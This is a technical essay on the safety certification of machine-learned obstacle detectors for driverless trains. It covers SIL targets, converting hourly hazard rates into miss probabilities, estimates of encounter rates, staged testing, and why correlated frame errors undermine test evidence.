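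A better reply is that the function is simple. An interlocking receives inputs such as "section 12 occupied" and "points 7 locked", and engineers have refined the rules for combining them over more than a century. The rules fit in a document that several people can read and check. Careful engineers could plausibly get such a program entirely right, which is much less plausible for a large program with vague requirements. The safe state also helps, because the software can cause harm only by wrongly permitting a movement, and designers can keep the part that grants permissions small. These are reasonable grounds for believing that the software has no dangerous faults, or almost none, although they are not a measurement of a 10⁻⁹ rate.

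### Where the argument breaks for a learned detector

A conventional argument for a learned detector fails first at the specification. Engineers would have to define what counts as an obstacle. A person or a car clearly counts and a plastic bag does not, but foxes, snowdrifts, branches of every size and tarpaulins that may cover something heavy are harder to classify. A rule based on size and position would settle some of these cases, and a railway needs one anyway. But the rule would be of little use for a proof, because it describes objects on the track, while the network receives a list of brightness values. An interlocking's specification is written in terms of the inputs it receives, whereas nobody can write down which lists of brightness values show a person at 300 m.

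Researchers can prove narrower properties of a network, for example that its answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof does not show that the original answer was right.

The code is a smaller problem. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) expect suppliers to meet the SIL requirements for a network's software easily, because the program only evaluates a fairly simple formula. A team could even prove that the code evaluates it correctly, but the proof would also hold for a network with random weights, which detects nothing. The detector's behaviour depends on its trained weights. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) note that safety then also depends on whether the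 training data are complete and free of bias.

EN 50716 has rules for configuration data, but they are hard to apply to a learned detector's weights. Suppliers often use one interlocking program at many stations and add data that describe the local tracks and signals. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, they have to check these data with functional tests and checklists, and one approved combination adds tables and formal design reviews. A reviewer can compare an entry for a set of points with the track plan, but a single weight has no meaning to check in this way. The training software is a further difficulty because it generates data that the detector executes. By the standard's definitions, it therefore seems to belong in the same class of tools as compilers, where an error can put a fault directly into the product.

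The other reason this justification does not carry over to learned detectors is that some misses are certain to remain. When a tester finds that an interlocking program sets a conflicting route, the programmers correct it, and the validator can refuse to release the software until they have. A network nearly always makes some errors on its validation data, and retraining may replace them with others. In the 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may commission a safety system known to react wrongly to certain data. They consider excluding those data and everything similar, or requiring error-free validation. They doubt the second option because errors could still turn up later in trials or service, and they conclude that railways will probably have to tolerate some errors and the resulting hazard rate. Excluding the known errors is also hard, because the train would need a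 reliable way to recognise a similar scene before the detector fails on it.

In the formula of Rushby and colleagues, p is zero for a detector with known misses. The remaining term, (1 − q)ⁿ, falls towards zero as the number of encounters grows. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 independent encounters without a miss. Confidence in the development process cannot raise that chance, which for a given number of encounters depends entirely on q.

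The argument cannot rely on the safe state either. A train can always stop, but something has to trigger the brakes. When an axle counter fails, the fault usually shows and the interlocking can react. When a detector misses a person, it outputs "clear", just as it does for an empty track. Designers could require positive evidence that the track is clear before the train proceeds, but a learned component that supplies this evidence can make the same mistake.

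Peleska and colleagues propose confining learned components to perception, so that the rest of the train's equipment can still be certified under the existing European standards. For the detector, they would add two newer standards: UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault. They think freight and metro trains could be certified this way, but not driverless high-speed passenger trains. In the 2020 paper on safety assessment, Braband and Schäbe object that a draft of UL 4600 sets out what a supplier has to argue but not how, and they quote its warning that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

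### Artificial intelligence in the standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as quoted by Braband and Schäbe, lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4 in its table of software architecture techniques. The explanation in part 7 describes programs that forecast faults, correct them or support maintenance. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the entry is meant for programs that make a control system unpredictable by changing its behaviour after a fault. In their view, it does not rule out the network in a detector, because that network is the function itself.

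They then replace the requirement for deterministic behaviour with statistical predictability. The supplier would use part of the failure allowance for random hardware faults to cover the network's errors, and the assessor would examine the network as a mathematical model. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. At SIL 1, a function that acts on demand may fail with a probability of up to 0.1. They allot half of that to the hardware and half to the algorithm, then divide the algorithm's half into 0.025 each for wrong classifications and for the chance that the training sample misrepresents the two groups.

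The calculation relies on the assumption that the measurement follows a normal distribution in each group. The 2022 article accepts that tests and operating experience can support only low levels such as SIL 1, and that higher levels will usually need an analytical model of how the data arise. Its route through IEC 61508 is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has such a model for the images that a train's cameras will record.

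Their reading of the entry is reasonable because it fits the explanation in part 7 well. It helps less under the railway standard, EN 50716, where the entry is "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no mention of fault correction. That standard lists the technique as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. This is a strong warning rather than a ban, so a supplier that used a learned detector would have to justify the choice.

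A revision is under way, but it will probably not remove the warning. The changes announced in CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), include guidance on machine learning outside safety-critical functions and in support tools, but no new ratings for SIL 1 to SIL 4. The committee may still add topics. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) lists the amendment's planned publication date as April 2027.

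### The charge of a double standard

A developer of learned detectors could object that railways demand a measured failure rate from the detector but accept interlocking software without one. The objection is partly justified. The software standard states that the absence of faults cannot be proved, and the service record of line 14 would not by itself support a SIL 4 claim. An assessor who rejects a detector only because no test has shown a rate of 10⁻⁹ is applying a requirement that conventional software does not meet either.

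The assessor still has different evidence in the two cases. A supplier of interlocking software can show a specification that people have checked, code that follows it, and no known dangerous fault at release, whereas the supplier of a detector has no complete specification and a list of obstacles that the network missed. Accepting the detector on process alone would also require a development process with a service record. Signalling engineers can point to decades of service with software developed under their rules, but nobody has operated learned detectors on driverless main-line trains for nearly as long.

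A detector does have the advantage that its errors are frequent enough to count. A few hundred staged obstacles give a usable estimate of its failure rate, whereas an interlocking program would almost certainly pass that many trials without a failure, so the trials could not be used to estimate its rate. The fault tree can leave software out only while there are good grounds for treating its failure rate as zero, so it is fair to ask the detector's supplier for a figure even though no interlocking supplier provides one.

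## Converting failures per hour into misses per obstacle

The supplier of a learned detector can count misses per obstacle, but the railway's targets limit failures per operating hour. Converting between the two requires knowing how often trains meet obstacles. An encounter is one approach of a train to one obstacle that the detector should report. The miss probability is the chance that the detector does not report that obstacle in time. It depends on how the detector's software combines the many frames from one approach.

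### The conversion formula

Suppose that a train has r encounters per operating hour on average, that the detector misses a share p of the obstacles, and that a share s of the misses leads to harm. Harmful misses then occur at an hourly rate of

h = r × p × s

To keep h within a target λ₀, the miss probability must be no higher than λ₀ / (r × s).

The simplest choice is s = 1, which treats every miss as harmful. The example encounter rate of one per 10,000 train-hours gives r = 10⁻⁴ per hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour then allows a miss probability of 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 100,000 encounters, while a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 10⁻³, or one in 1,000.

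The more often a train meets obstacles, the lower the detector's miss probability must be. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands on the detector every 24 hours. At that rate, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows a miss probability of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and a limit of 10⁻⁷ allows 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. They give no source for the two demands, which also include periods when fog or a covered lens degrades the sensor data. One of their detector modules has a miss probability of 0.0016, so with two demands a day it produces 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, about 1,300 times their target of 10⁻⁷. (They print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly the result for one demand a day.) At the example encounter rate, the same module would miss at only 1.6 times the target rate.

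Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes a similar conversion for a learned detector that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, and Pai halves this figure to get a limit per sign, because an average flight passes two signs. Railways can't count obstacles in advance the way airports can count signs, so they have to estimate how many trees will fall and how many people will trespass.

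### When a miss leads to harm

Many misses do no harm. A person may step aside without a warning, or the train may push a branch off the rails. In other cases, the train would have hit the obstacle even if the detector had reported it promptly, because there was too little distance to stop.

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drivers avoid only about 12% of collisions across all conditions. If a detector could prevent the same share, only 12% of its misses would lead to a collision that detection would have prevented. For a target of 10⁻⁹, setting s to 0.12 raises the allowed miss probability from 10⁻⁵ to about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is probably too generous, because braking that starts too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe. A tolerable hazard rate applies to the miss itself, and analysts may already have set it higher because many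 misses are harmless. A railway must check for this, because dividing by s would then count the same allowance twice.

The harm also depends on how late the detector reports the obstacle. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) considers a train approaching a stranded car at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s². If the detector reports the car at 652 m, the train can stop. The paper assumes that the car's driver can hear the horn from at most 350 m. If the detector reports the car at that distance, the train hits it at about 88 km/h, but the driver has about 11 seconds to get out. At 100 m, the impact speed is about 120 km/h and the driver has 3 seconds.

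Tagiew therefore considers a plain miss rate unsuitable for main lines and proposes a curve that plots the distance at which a detector has reported X% of the obstacles it approaches against its false alarms per hour. Developers move along the curve by changing the detection threshold. The metric is meant to help predict the number of accidents in a given operational design domain, but analysts would also need the timetable, route geometry, trains' braking performance, frequency of obstacles and consequences of collisions. In the formula above, they would replace p × s with the average harm over all the distances at which the detector reports obstacles.

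The curve describes a detector better than a single miss rate, but it does not shorten the test. If a report closer than 350 m comes too late, testers can show a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ only by showing that the detector reports 99.999% of obstacles at 350 m or farther, which again takes hundreds of thousands of encounters. Tagiew drew the published curves by intuition, for two imaginary detectors, and asked developers to send in real measurements. For false alarms that trigger emergency braking, the article cites a proposed limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Under that limit, the example fleet could make up to 500 needless emergency stops a year, which equals its yearly number of obstacle encounters at the example rate.

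### No saving in natural operation

If testers wait for obstacles to turn up, demonstrating a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ takes just as long as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though it looks much easier. By the same zero-failure calculation as for hours, testers need about 3/p independent encounters without a miss for 95% confidence. Encounters occur once every 1/r hours of operation on average, so the test takes about 3/(r × p) hours. With s = 1, r × p is the target rate λ₀, so the test takes the same 3/λ₀ hours as before.

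The example fleet has 500 encounters a year, so it would take 600 years to accumulate the 300,000 encounters without a miss needed to support a miss probability of 10⁻⁵. If each train had two encounters every 24 hours, the fleet would have about 417,000 a year but would need 250 million without a miss, which would also take 600 years.

Counting hours has an advantage over counting encounters. If testers see no miss in 3/λ₀ hours, and would have noticed one, they can put an upper limit on r × p without knowing r or p. They would need a figure for r to claim anything about the hourly rate from a separate measurement of p.

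### Staged encounters

The conversion saves time only if testers can present obstacles more often than they occur naturally. In one of the driving simulator studies that Tagiew and Balaji describe, drivers met eight obstacles in about 35 minutes, a rate more than 100,000 times the example encounter rate. On a real track, a crew has to place an obstacle, run a train towards it, stop the train or remove the obstacle in time, and return the train to the start. In the table, this cycle is assumed to take 15 minutes, and the crew is assumed to work 5,000 hours a year.

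| Target per hour | Encounter rate | Allowed miss probability | Staged encounters without a miss | Time on one test track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 million | 125 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 250 million | 12,500 years |

A railway could stage the 3,000 encounters in the top row. It might manage 300,000 by using several tracks for a few years, although each needs a closed line, a train, staff and a stock of dummies. The programme would have to start again whenever the network was retrained. With two encounters a day, staged tests on real track are impractical for either target.

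Staged obstacles also differ from real ones. The simulator studies used only orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm wide, to represent everything from people to fallen objects, and placed them all on straight and nearly level track. Even a better set of dummies would leave out most of what trains meet. The Serbian train drivers surveyed in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) mentioned empty boxes, small stones, bits of vegetation and a snowman. They judged people partly by body language, which a dummy on a stand does not reproduce, and they would brake much earlier for a small child than for a track worker.

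Leaving kinds of obstacles out of the tests matters more as the required miss probability falls. Suppose the staged obstacles represent 99.9% of real encounters and the detector never misses them. If it misses one in ten of the remaining 0.1%, its true miss probability is 10⁻⁴. That comfortably meets a limit of 10⁻³ but is ten times too high for 10⁻⁵, and further runs with the same dummies would not reveal the problem. Three thousand varied encounters can therefore provide useful evidence for 10⁻³, but for 10⁻⁵ the testers would have to know the population of obstacles down to kinds that make up one encounter in 100,000.

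The mix of conditions also affects the measured miss rate, as it does in ordinary operation. A crew that stages most encounters by day can weight the results to correct for this, but only if it knows what share of real encounters happens at night.

Tagiew and Balaji add that obstacles are much rarer in ordinary service than in experiments, which makes the experiments less realistic. This is a serious problem in tests of drivers, who pay closer attention when they expect an obstacle. It matters less for a network with fixed weights, because the rarity of obstacles does not change how it processes its input. The published simulator data make it difficult to compare drivers with networks, because the 711 measurements do not include the number of obstacles that the drivers missed.

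### Low-demand and high-demand operation

IEC 61508 has a separate mode, called low-demand, for functions that rarely have to act. A demand is an event to which the function must respond, such as excess pressure in a tank or, for a detector, an obstacle. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains the three modes as they appear in IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry. Demands come no more than once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

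IEC 61508 bases the SIL of a low-demand function on its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which for a detector is its miss probability. For the other modes of operation, it uses dangerous failures per hour. The PFD bands below come from the standard as reproduced by Intertek (2026), a testing company. The last two columns multiply them by an encounter rate.

| Level | PFD | Misses per hour at 1 encounter in 10,000 hours | Misses per hour at 2 encounters a day |
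|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.3 × 10⁻³ |

*Hazardous event rate*, another post on Analog Devices' blog, points out that the two measures give the same SIL at one demand in 10,000 hours. That is also the example encounter rate, so the choice of measure makes no difference there. At two encounters a day, however, a detector with a SIL 4 miss probability would produce up to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is in the hourly band for SIL 1.

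A train that runs 5,000 hours a year at the example rate has one encounter every two years, so its detector would count as a low-demand function. If encounters happen more than once per 5,000 hours, or once a year, the detector becomes a high-demand function. It could arguably also be classed as continuous mode, because a driverless train keeps moving only while the detector reports a clear track.

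The mode affects the target as well as the units. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 allows either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Their example is a valve system that releases gas to a flare. When demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, a limit in failures per hour would stay the same, but the required PFD tightens from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

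These rules suit hardware better than a neural network. A jammed valve stays jammed until somebody tests it, so its PFD depends on the interval between tests. In the flare example, the parts fail at a combined rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a test every 2,439 hours keeps the average PFD at 5 × 10⁻³. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, a page with extracts from older IEC guidance, limits low-demand mode to functions that face at most two demands per test interval. The hazard rate for hardware also has a ceiling because, as Analog Devices explains, dangerous events cannot occur more often than undetected hardware failures, however frequent the demands.

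A network that misses one person has not broken down, and it may detect the next person and miss the one after that. Testing it more often does not improve it. Its misses per hour are limited only by its encounters per hour, and doubling the encounters doubles the misses. An hourly failure rate for a network therefore means little unless the supplier also states the encounter rate on which it is based.

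### Estimating the encounter rate

Railways record collisions, but few record the encounters with obstacles that end without one. Rosić and colleagues found the most detailed records in Denmark. For 2019, the Danish authority listed 13 serious and 186 minor accidents involving obstacles, along with more than 1,200 precursors, mostly near misses with people and at level crossings. Counting accidents and precursors together, there were about seven events for every accident.

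Rosić and colleagues also surveyed 68 Serbian drivers with an average of 21.7 years' experience, who reported 174 collisions and 569 near misses over their careers. If each drove 1,000 hours a year, that is one collision or near miss per 2,000 hours. Most drivers gave exact numbers only for collisions with trains, landslides and people, so the other figures are partly guesses.

Lahneche and colleagues tried to work out the obstacle rate from accidents alone. They assume that obstacles are equally common everywhere, and that drivers at night or on a curve never see one early enough to stop. Every obstacle in those conditions would then cause a recorded accident. Straight track by day made up 41.6% of train running but only 33.7% of accidents, so the accident rate there was 28% lower than elsewhere. They attribute the difference to the drivers' braking.

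The paper's records contain 921 accidents over 25 months in one European region with about 700 train trips a day. The paper assumes that a trip lasts 1.5 hours, which gives roughly 800,000 train-hours, or one accident per 870 hours. Adding the collisions that drivers avoided brings the estimate to one encounter per 770 hours, 13 times the example rate. This estimate includes encounters with wild animals, trees and stones thrown at trains. The operating hours are also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere describes the region's 140 trains as running constantly, which would mean one accident per 2,800 hours.

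The assumption about darkness and curves probably makes the estimate too low. Someone who hears the train on a dark night and steps off the track has caused an encounter but not an accident. If the region had as many near misses per accident as Denmark, there would be about one encounter every 120 hours. This figure is crude because the two sets of records cover different countries and kinds of event. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, with s = 1. A target of 10⁻⁹ would be 100 times stricter in every row.

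| Basis of the estimate | Hours per encounter | Allowed miss probability | Staged encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption by Gleirscher and colleagues | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 million |
| Regional accidents with the Danish near-miss ratio | 120 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 250,000 |
| Regional accidents plus avoided collisions | 770 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 |
| Serbian drivers' recollections | 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
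| Example encounter rate | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 800, and any error in r changes the calculated hazard rate by the same factor. If a railway assumes one encounter in 10,000 hours and the true figure is one in 1,000, a detector that just meets the resulting limit will have ten times the permitted hazard rate. Chance explains little of the spread, since the statistical uncertainty with 921 accidents is only about 6% either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count and from encounters that nobody recorded.

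Part of the spread should cancel in the formula. Counting every near miss raises r but lowers s, because many of the people counted would have stepped aside anyway. The analyst must therefore use the same definition of an encounter for both. Near-miss records cannot supply s by themselves, because a driver was usually watching in those encounters and could sound the horn or brake. In Denmark, about a seventh of the recorded events ended in an accident, and without anyone watching, the share would lie between that and one.

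The encounter rate should also match the obstacles to which the target applies. If a railway adopts 10⁻⁹ per hour because a landslide could derail a full train, the relevant r is the rate of landslides and similarly heavy obstacles. If these make up one in 100 encounters at the example rate, r is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the allowed miss probability is 10⁻³, the same as for people on the track under a target of 10⁻⁷. If they make up one in 1,000, the allowed miss probability is 10⁻², which is the target that the safe.trAIn project chose. But rare obstacles leave few records, so chance strongly affects the estimated rate. Denmark's 13 serious accidents in 2019 are compatible with a long-run average of 7 to 22 a year, so a miss probability derived from them would be uncertain by a factor of three even without any disagreement over definitions.

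## From errors in single frames to missed obstacles

A railway that knows its encounter rate exactly still needs the detector's miss probability, which developers rarely measure. They usually test detectors on single frames and count the errors per frame. To convert that count into misses per obstacle, an analyst has to know at what distance the errors happen and whether they happen together.

### What a frame score measures

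Before a test, people mark every object in the test frames with a box. A box drawn by the detector counts as correct if it overlaps a marked box enough, commonly when the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. Recall is the share of marked boxes that the detector finds, and precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Lowering the detection threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

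AP combines misses with false alarms and badly placed boxes, so an AP of 70 does not mean that the detector finds 70% of objects. A box that covers a third of a person counts as an error, although it would be enough to make a train brake. A person on the far platform counts as much as a person between the rails. Tagiew also objects that AP scores single images rather than the whole sequence a train records as it approaches an obstacle.

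Road vehicles have the same problem. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, examined published outlines of safety cases for automated driving. One outline includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. It includes no argument for how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

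### The frames that count

A detection is timely if the detector reports the obstacle while the train can still stop short of it. Suppose a train travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, and brakes at 0.7 m/s², somewhat more gently than in the earlier examples. Its stopping distance is 33.3² / (2 × 0.7), or about 794 m. If the detector has a range of 1,000 m, the train covers 206 m in 6.2 seconds before it must start braking. At ten frames a second, the detector has 62 frames in which to report the obstacle, minus those that pass while the computer and the brakes respond.

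This margin shrinks to 19 frames at 130 km/h and to none above about 135 km/h. Hyde, Ulianov and colleagues, in *Use cases for obstacle detection and track intrusion detection systems*, set a range of up to 2,000 m for the on-board part of SMART2, a European research project. That would give 362 frames at 120 km/h, but only where the line is straight enough to see that far.

Recall over a whole approach doesn't show whether the detector found the obstacle in time. Without braking, the train would cover the 1,000 m in 30 seconds, or 300 frames. A detector that misses the obstacle in the first 62 frames and finds it in the other 238 has a recall of 79%, but reports the obstacle too late. This pattern is plausible because a distant object covers few pixels. Tagiew also notes that computer vision systems vary less than human drivers in the distance at which they first detect an object, so a system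 may go from missing the object to finding it fairly abruptly.

Drivers would also do badly by this definition. In Russian field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji list, people noticed an adult-sized target at 323 m on average and a child-sized one at 186 m, even in good light. If someone steps onto the track 400 m ahead of a fast train, neither a driver nor a detector could report them in time, so testers need to count such cases separately.

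### Why the frames cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of the timely frames, and a single report is enough to stop the train. If the errors in different frames were independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in all 62 frames would be 0.1⁶², or 10⁻⁶². Five frames would be enough to reach 10⁻⁵, the miss probability allowed at the example encounter rate for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A supplier could then claim SIL 4 after measuring the frame error rate on a few hundred images.

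Now suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is invisible to the detector throughout the approach. It might be a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge, or an object unlike anything in the training data. The detector still misses all other obstacles in 10% of frames, independently. The probability of missing an obstacle completely is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1⁶² ≈ 10⁻³

Reducing the frame error rate for the visible obstacles from 10% to 1% would not change this result. The invisible group is hard to notice in the overall frame error rate, which it raises only from 10% to 10.09%. Testers could also miss the group, since even if they staged encounters with 1,000 different obstacles, there would be a 37% chance that none were invisible to the detector.

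Whether errors persist from frame to frame depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, they treat the errors in each frame as independent, but if the vehicle's reflective surface causes them, they recur in every frame. Their safety-case template therefore calls for a separate formula for each condition, linking the frame error rates to the hazardous sequence of errors. This approach is sound, but somebody has to list the conditions and find out how strongly the errors correlate in each.

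Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the German safe.trAIn project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with unreliability in corner cases. Developers would first need a way to identify the corner cases within the operational design domain. Zeller and Schnitzer also say that setting pass marks for the metrics takes expert judgement, because their effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. A pass mark for recall chosen this way has no calculated link to a hazard rate.

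Some simulation evidence suggests that the timing of errors matters more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle while the car's detector failed in various patterns. Detecting the vehicle more often prevented more collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A developer who raises recall from 90% to 95% may prevent few additional collisions if the longest gaps remain the same.

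### How much information a run of frames contains

Statisticians express the cost of correlated measurements as an effective sample size. If the errors in n independent frames each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If the errors in any two frames have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The n frames then measure the average error rate only as precisely as

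n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames would. For 62 frames with a correlation of 0.9, this is 62 / 55.9, or about 1.1. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.0, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 8.7. A faster camera helps very little. With 620 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the result is still 1.1, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, but a high value is likely because the obstacle's image grows by only about a quarter in height between 1,000 m and 794 m, and the light and background hardly change. Ignoring this correlation makes a test look far more precise than it is. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the measured frame error rate, based on the number of test frames and assuming a representative sample. If the frames came in runs of 62 with a correlation of 0.9, that margin would be about 7.5 times too narrow.

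The effective sample size describes how precisely the frames measure an average error rate, not the probability of missing an obstacle in every frame. In the example with one invisible obstacle in 1,000, the correlation across all encounters is only about 0.009, so 62 frames have an effective sample size of 40. Treating them as 40 independent frames would give a miss probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the actual probability is 10⁻³. A low measured correlation therefore doesn't justify multiplying the frame error rates, because a small group of obstacles that the detector never detects can account for most of the miss probability.

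### Millions of labels and a few hundred encounters

A test set can contain millions of labels but few separate encounters. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño et al., 2026) describes a collection from the German infrastructure company DB InfraGO with 7,052,055 labels, about 1.45 million of them for people. The labels come from 88.2 minutes of recordings, in 263 sequences that last 20 seconds on average. The same person receives a new label in each frame and in each sensor's image. A commuter train recorded 194 of the sequences on one 23 km stretch of line in Hamburg.

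If a detector made no errors on this collection, treating every label as an independent trial would give an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the miss probability, at 95% confidence. Treating every sequence as one encounter would give 1.1%, about 27,000 times higher. The second figure is crude, because one sequence may show many people at a station and another may show nobody on the track. It is still much closer to the truth, and it shows why a collection can be well suited to training a network but provide little evidence about rare misses.

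Artificial obstacles do not necessarily add much variety. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) inserts each of six virtual objects (a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant) into three real railway recordings of 100 frames each, which gives 1,800 frames but only 18 sequences. Even if a detector found the object in every sequence, its miss probability could still be as high as 15%. That figure treats the sequences as 18 independent tests, which overstates the evidence because they reuse the same six objects.

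Gleirscher and colleagues recognise the need for independence. They assume that testers draw from a large database of images showing obstacles on the track, and that the kind of obstacle in each image drawn is independent of the kinds in the others. They group images that the network treats alike into classes and keep drawing until every class has appeared at least once. If a substantial number of images fit no class, they retrain the network and start again. With 1,000 equally common classes, this would take about 7,500 draws on average. The method gives stronger evidence than a raw frame score, but its assumption fails if the database holds 62 nearly identical images of each obstacle. Testers would then have to draw encounters at random first and pick one frame from each.

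Measurements of people have the same weakness. The 711 reactions that Tagiew and Balaji published came from 43 drivers, about 17 per driver. If two reactions by the same driver had a correlation of 0.3, the set would give about as much information as 126 independent reactions.

### Tracking, confirmation and false stops

A practical detector does not stop the train for a detection in a single frame, because that would cause too many false stops. At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36 million frames in 1,000 hours. If the railway accepts one false stop in that time, the false-alarm rate after all filtering can be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per frame. At that rate, the example fleet would still make 5,000 needless stops a year.

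Developers use two kinds of filter. The first, a tracker, links detections of the same object in successive frames, predicts where the object should appear next, and keeps it on record through short gaps. In a road-vehicle example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But a tracker can only keep an object on record once the detector has found it, so it doesn't help with an obstacle that the detector never finds.

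The other filter is k-of-n confirmation, in which the software reports an obstacle only if it detects one in at least k of n frames. Suppose it checks separate blocks of five frames and requires three detections. If false alarms occur independently with a small probability f per frame, a block triggers a false report with probability about 10f³. There are 7.2 million blocks in 1,000 hours, so if one false stop is allowed in that time, f can be about 0.0024, or one false alarm in 400 frames. Confirmation seems to raise the tolerable false-alarm rate per frame by a factor of about 90,000.

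Like misses, however, false alarms are not independent. A shadow or a signpost that looks like a person will probably do so for several frames in a row. At a rate of 0.0024, the detector raises about 86,000 false alarms in 1,000 hours. If one of them lasts long enough to pass the three-of-five rule, it uses up the entire allowance. Trains also pass the same signpost every day. Engineers can tell the software to ignore that spot, but then it may ignore a person standing there.

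Confirmation also delays and prevents real detections. A block of five frames takes half a second, during which a train at 120 km/h travels 17 m. The effect is more serious for distant obstacles that the detector finds only occasionally. Suppose it has a 20% chance of detecting such an obstacle in each timely frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that it misses the obstacle in all 62 frames is about one in a million, but the chance that none of the 12 complete blocks contains at least three detections is 49%. Overlapping blocks would reduce this figure, but a rule strict enough to suppress false stops will always reject some timely detections.

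A small experiment shows the trade-off between missed intrusions and false alarms. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) tested a prototype with an infrared motion sensor and an ultrasonic distance sensor, which is much simpler than a learned detector on a train. The infrared sensor alone detected all 40 intrusions but also produced 39 false alarms. Requiring the ultrasonic sensor to confirm the distance eliminated the false alarms but reduced detections to 34. Weighing the two signals by probability, instead of applying a strict rule to each, raised detections to 38, still without false alarms. However, the experiment was far too small to show a false alarm rate as low as one in 1,000 hours of operation.

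### Measured performance in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on learned rail detectors mostly reports AP per marked box, at distances too short for a fast train. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based detector trained for distances of up to 250 m, using a public German dataset of 1,534 frames from 21 sequences. On the test frames, the detector reached an AP of 76.7 for people and 96.8 for road vehicles.

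The second score is high, but the paper acknowledges that the training and test frames came largely from the same sequences, so the network may have been trained on images of the same vehicle taken moments earlier. On a different part of the data, a separate module for distant objects detected none of the road vehicles, all of which were 200 to 250 m away. Even with perfect detection at 250 m, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² could stop in time only from about 67 km/h or less. That range would be ample for a depot run at 40 km/h, where the train needs 88 m to stop.

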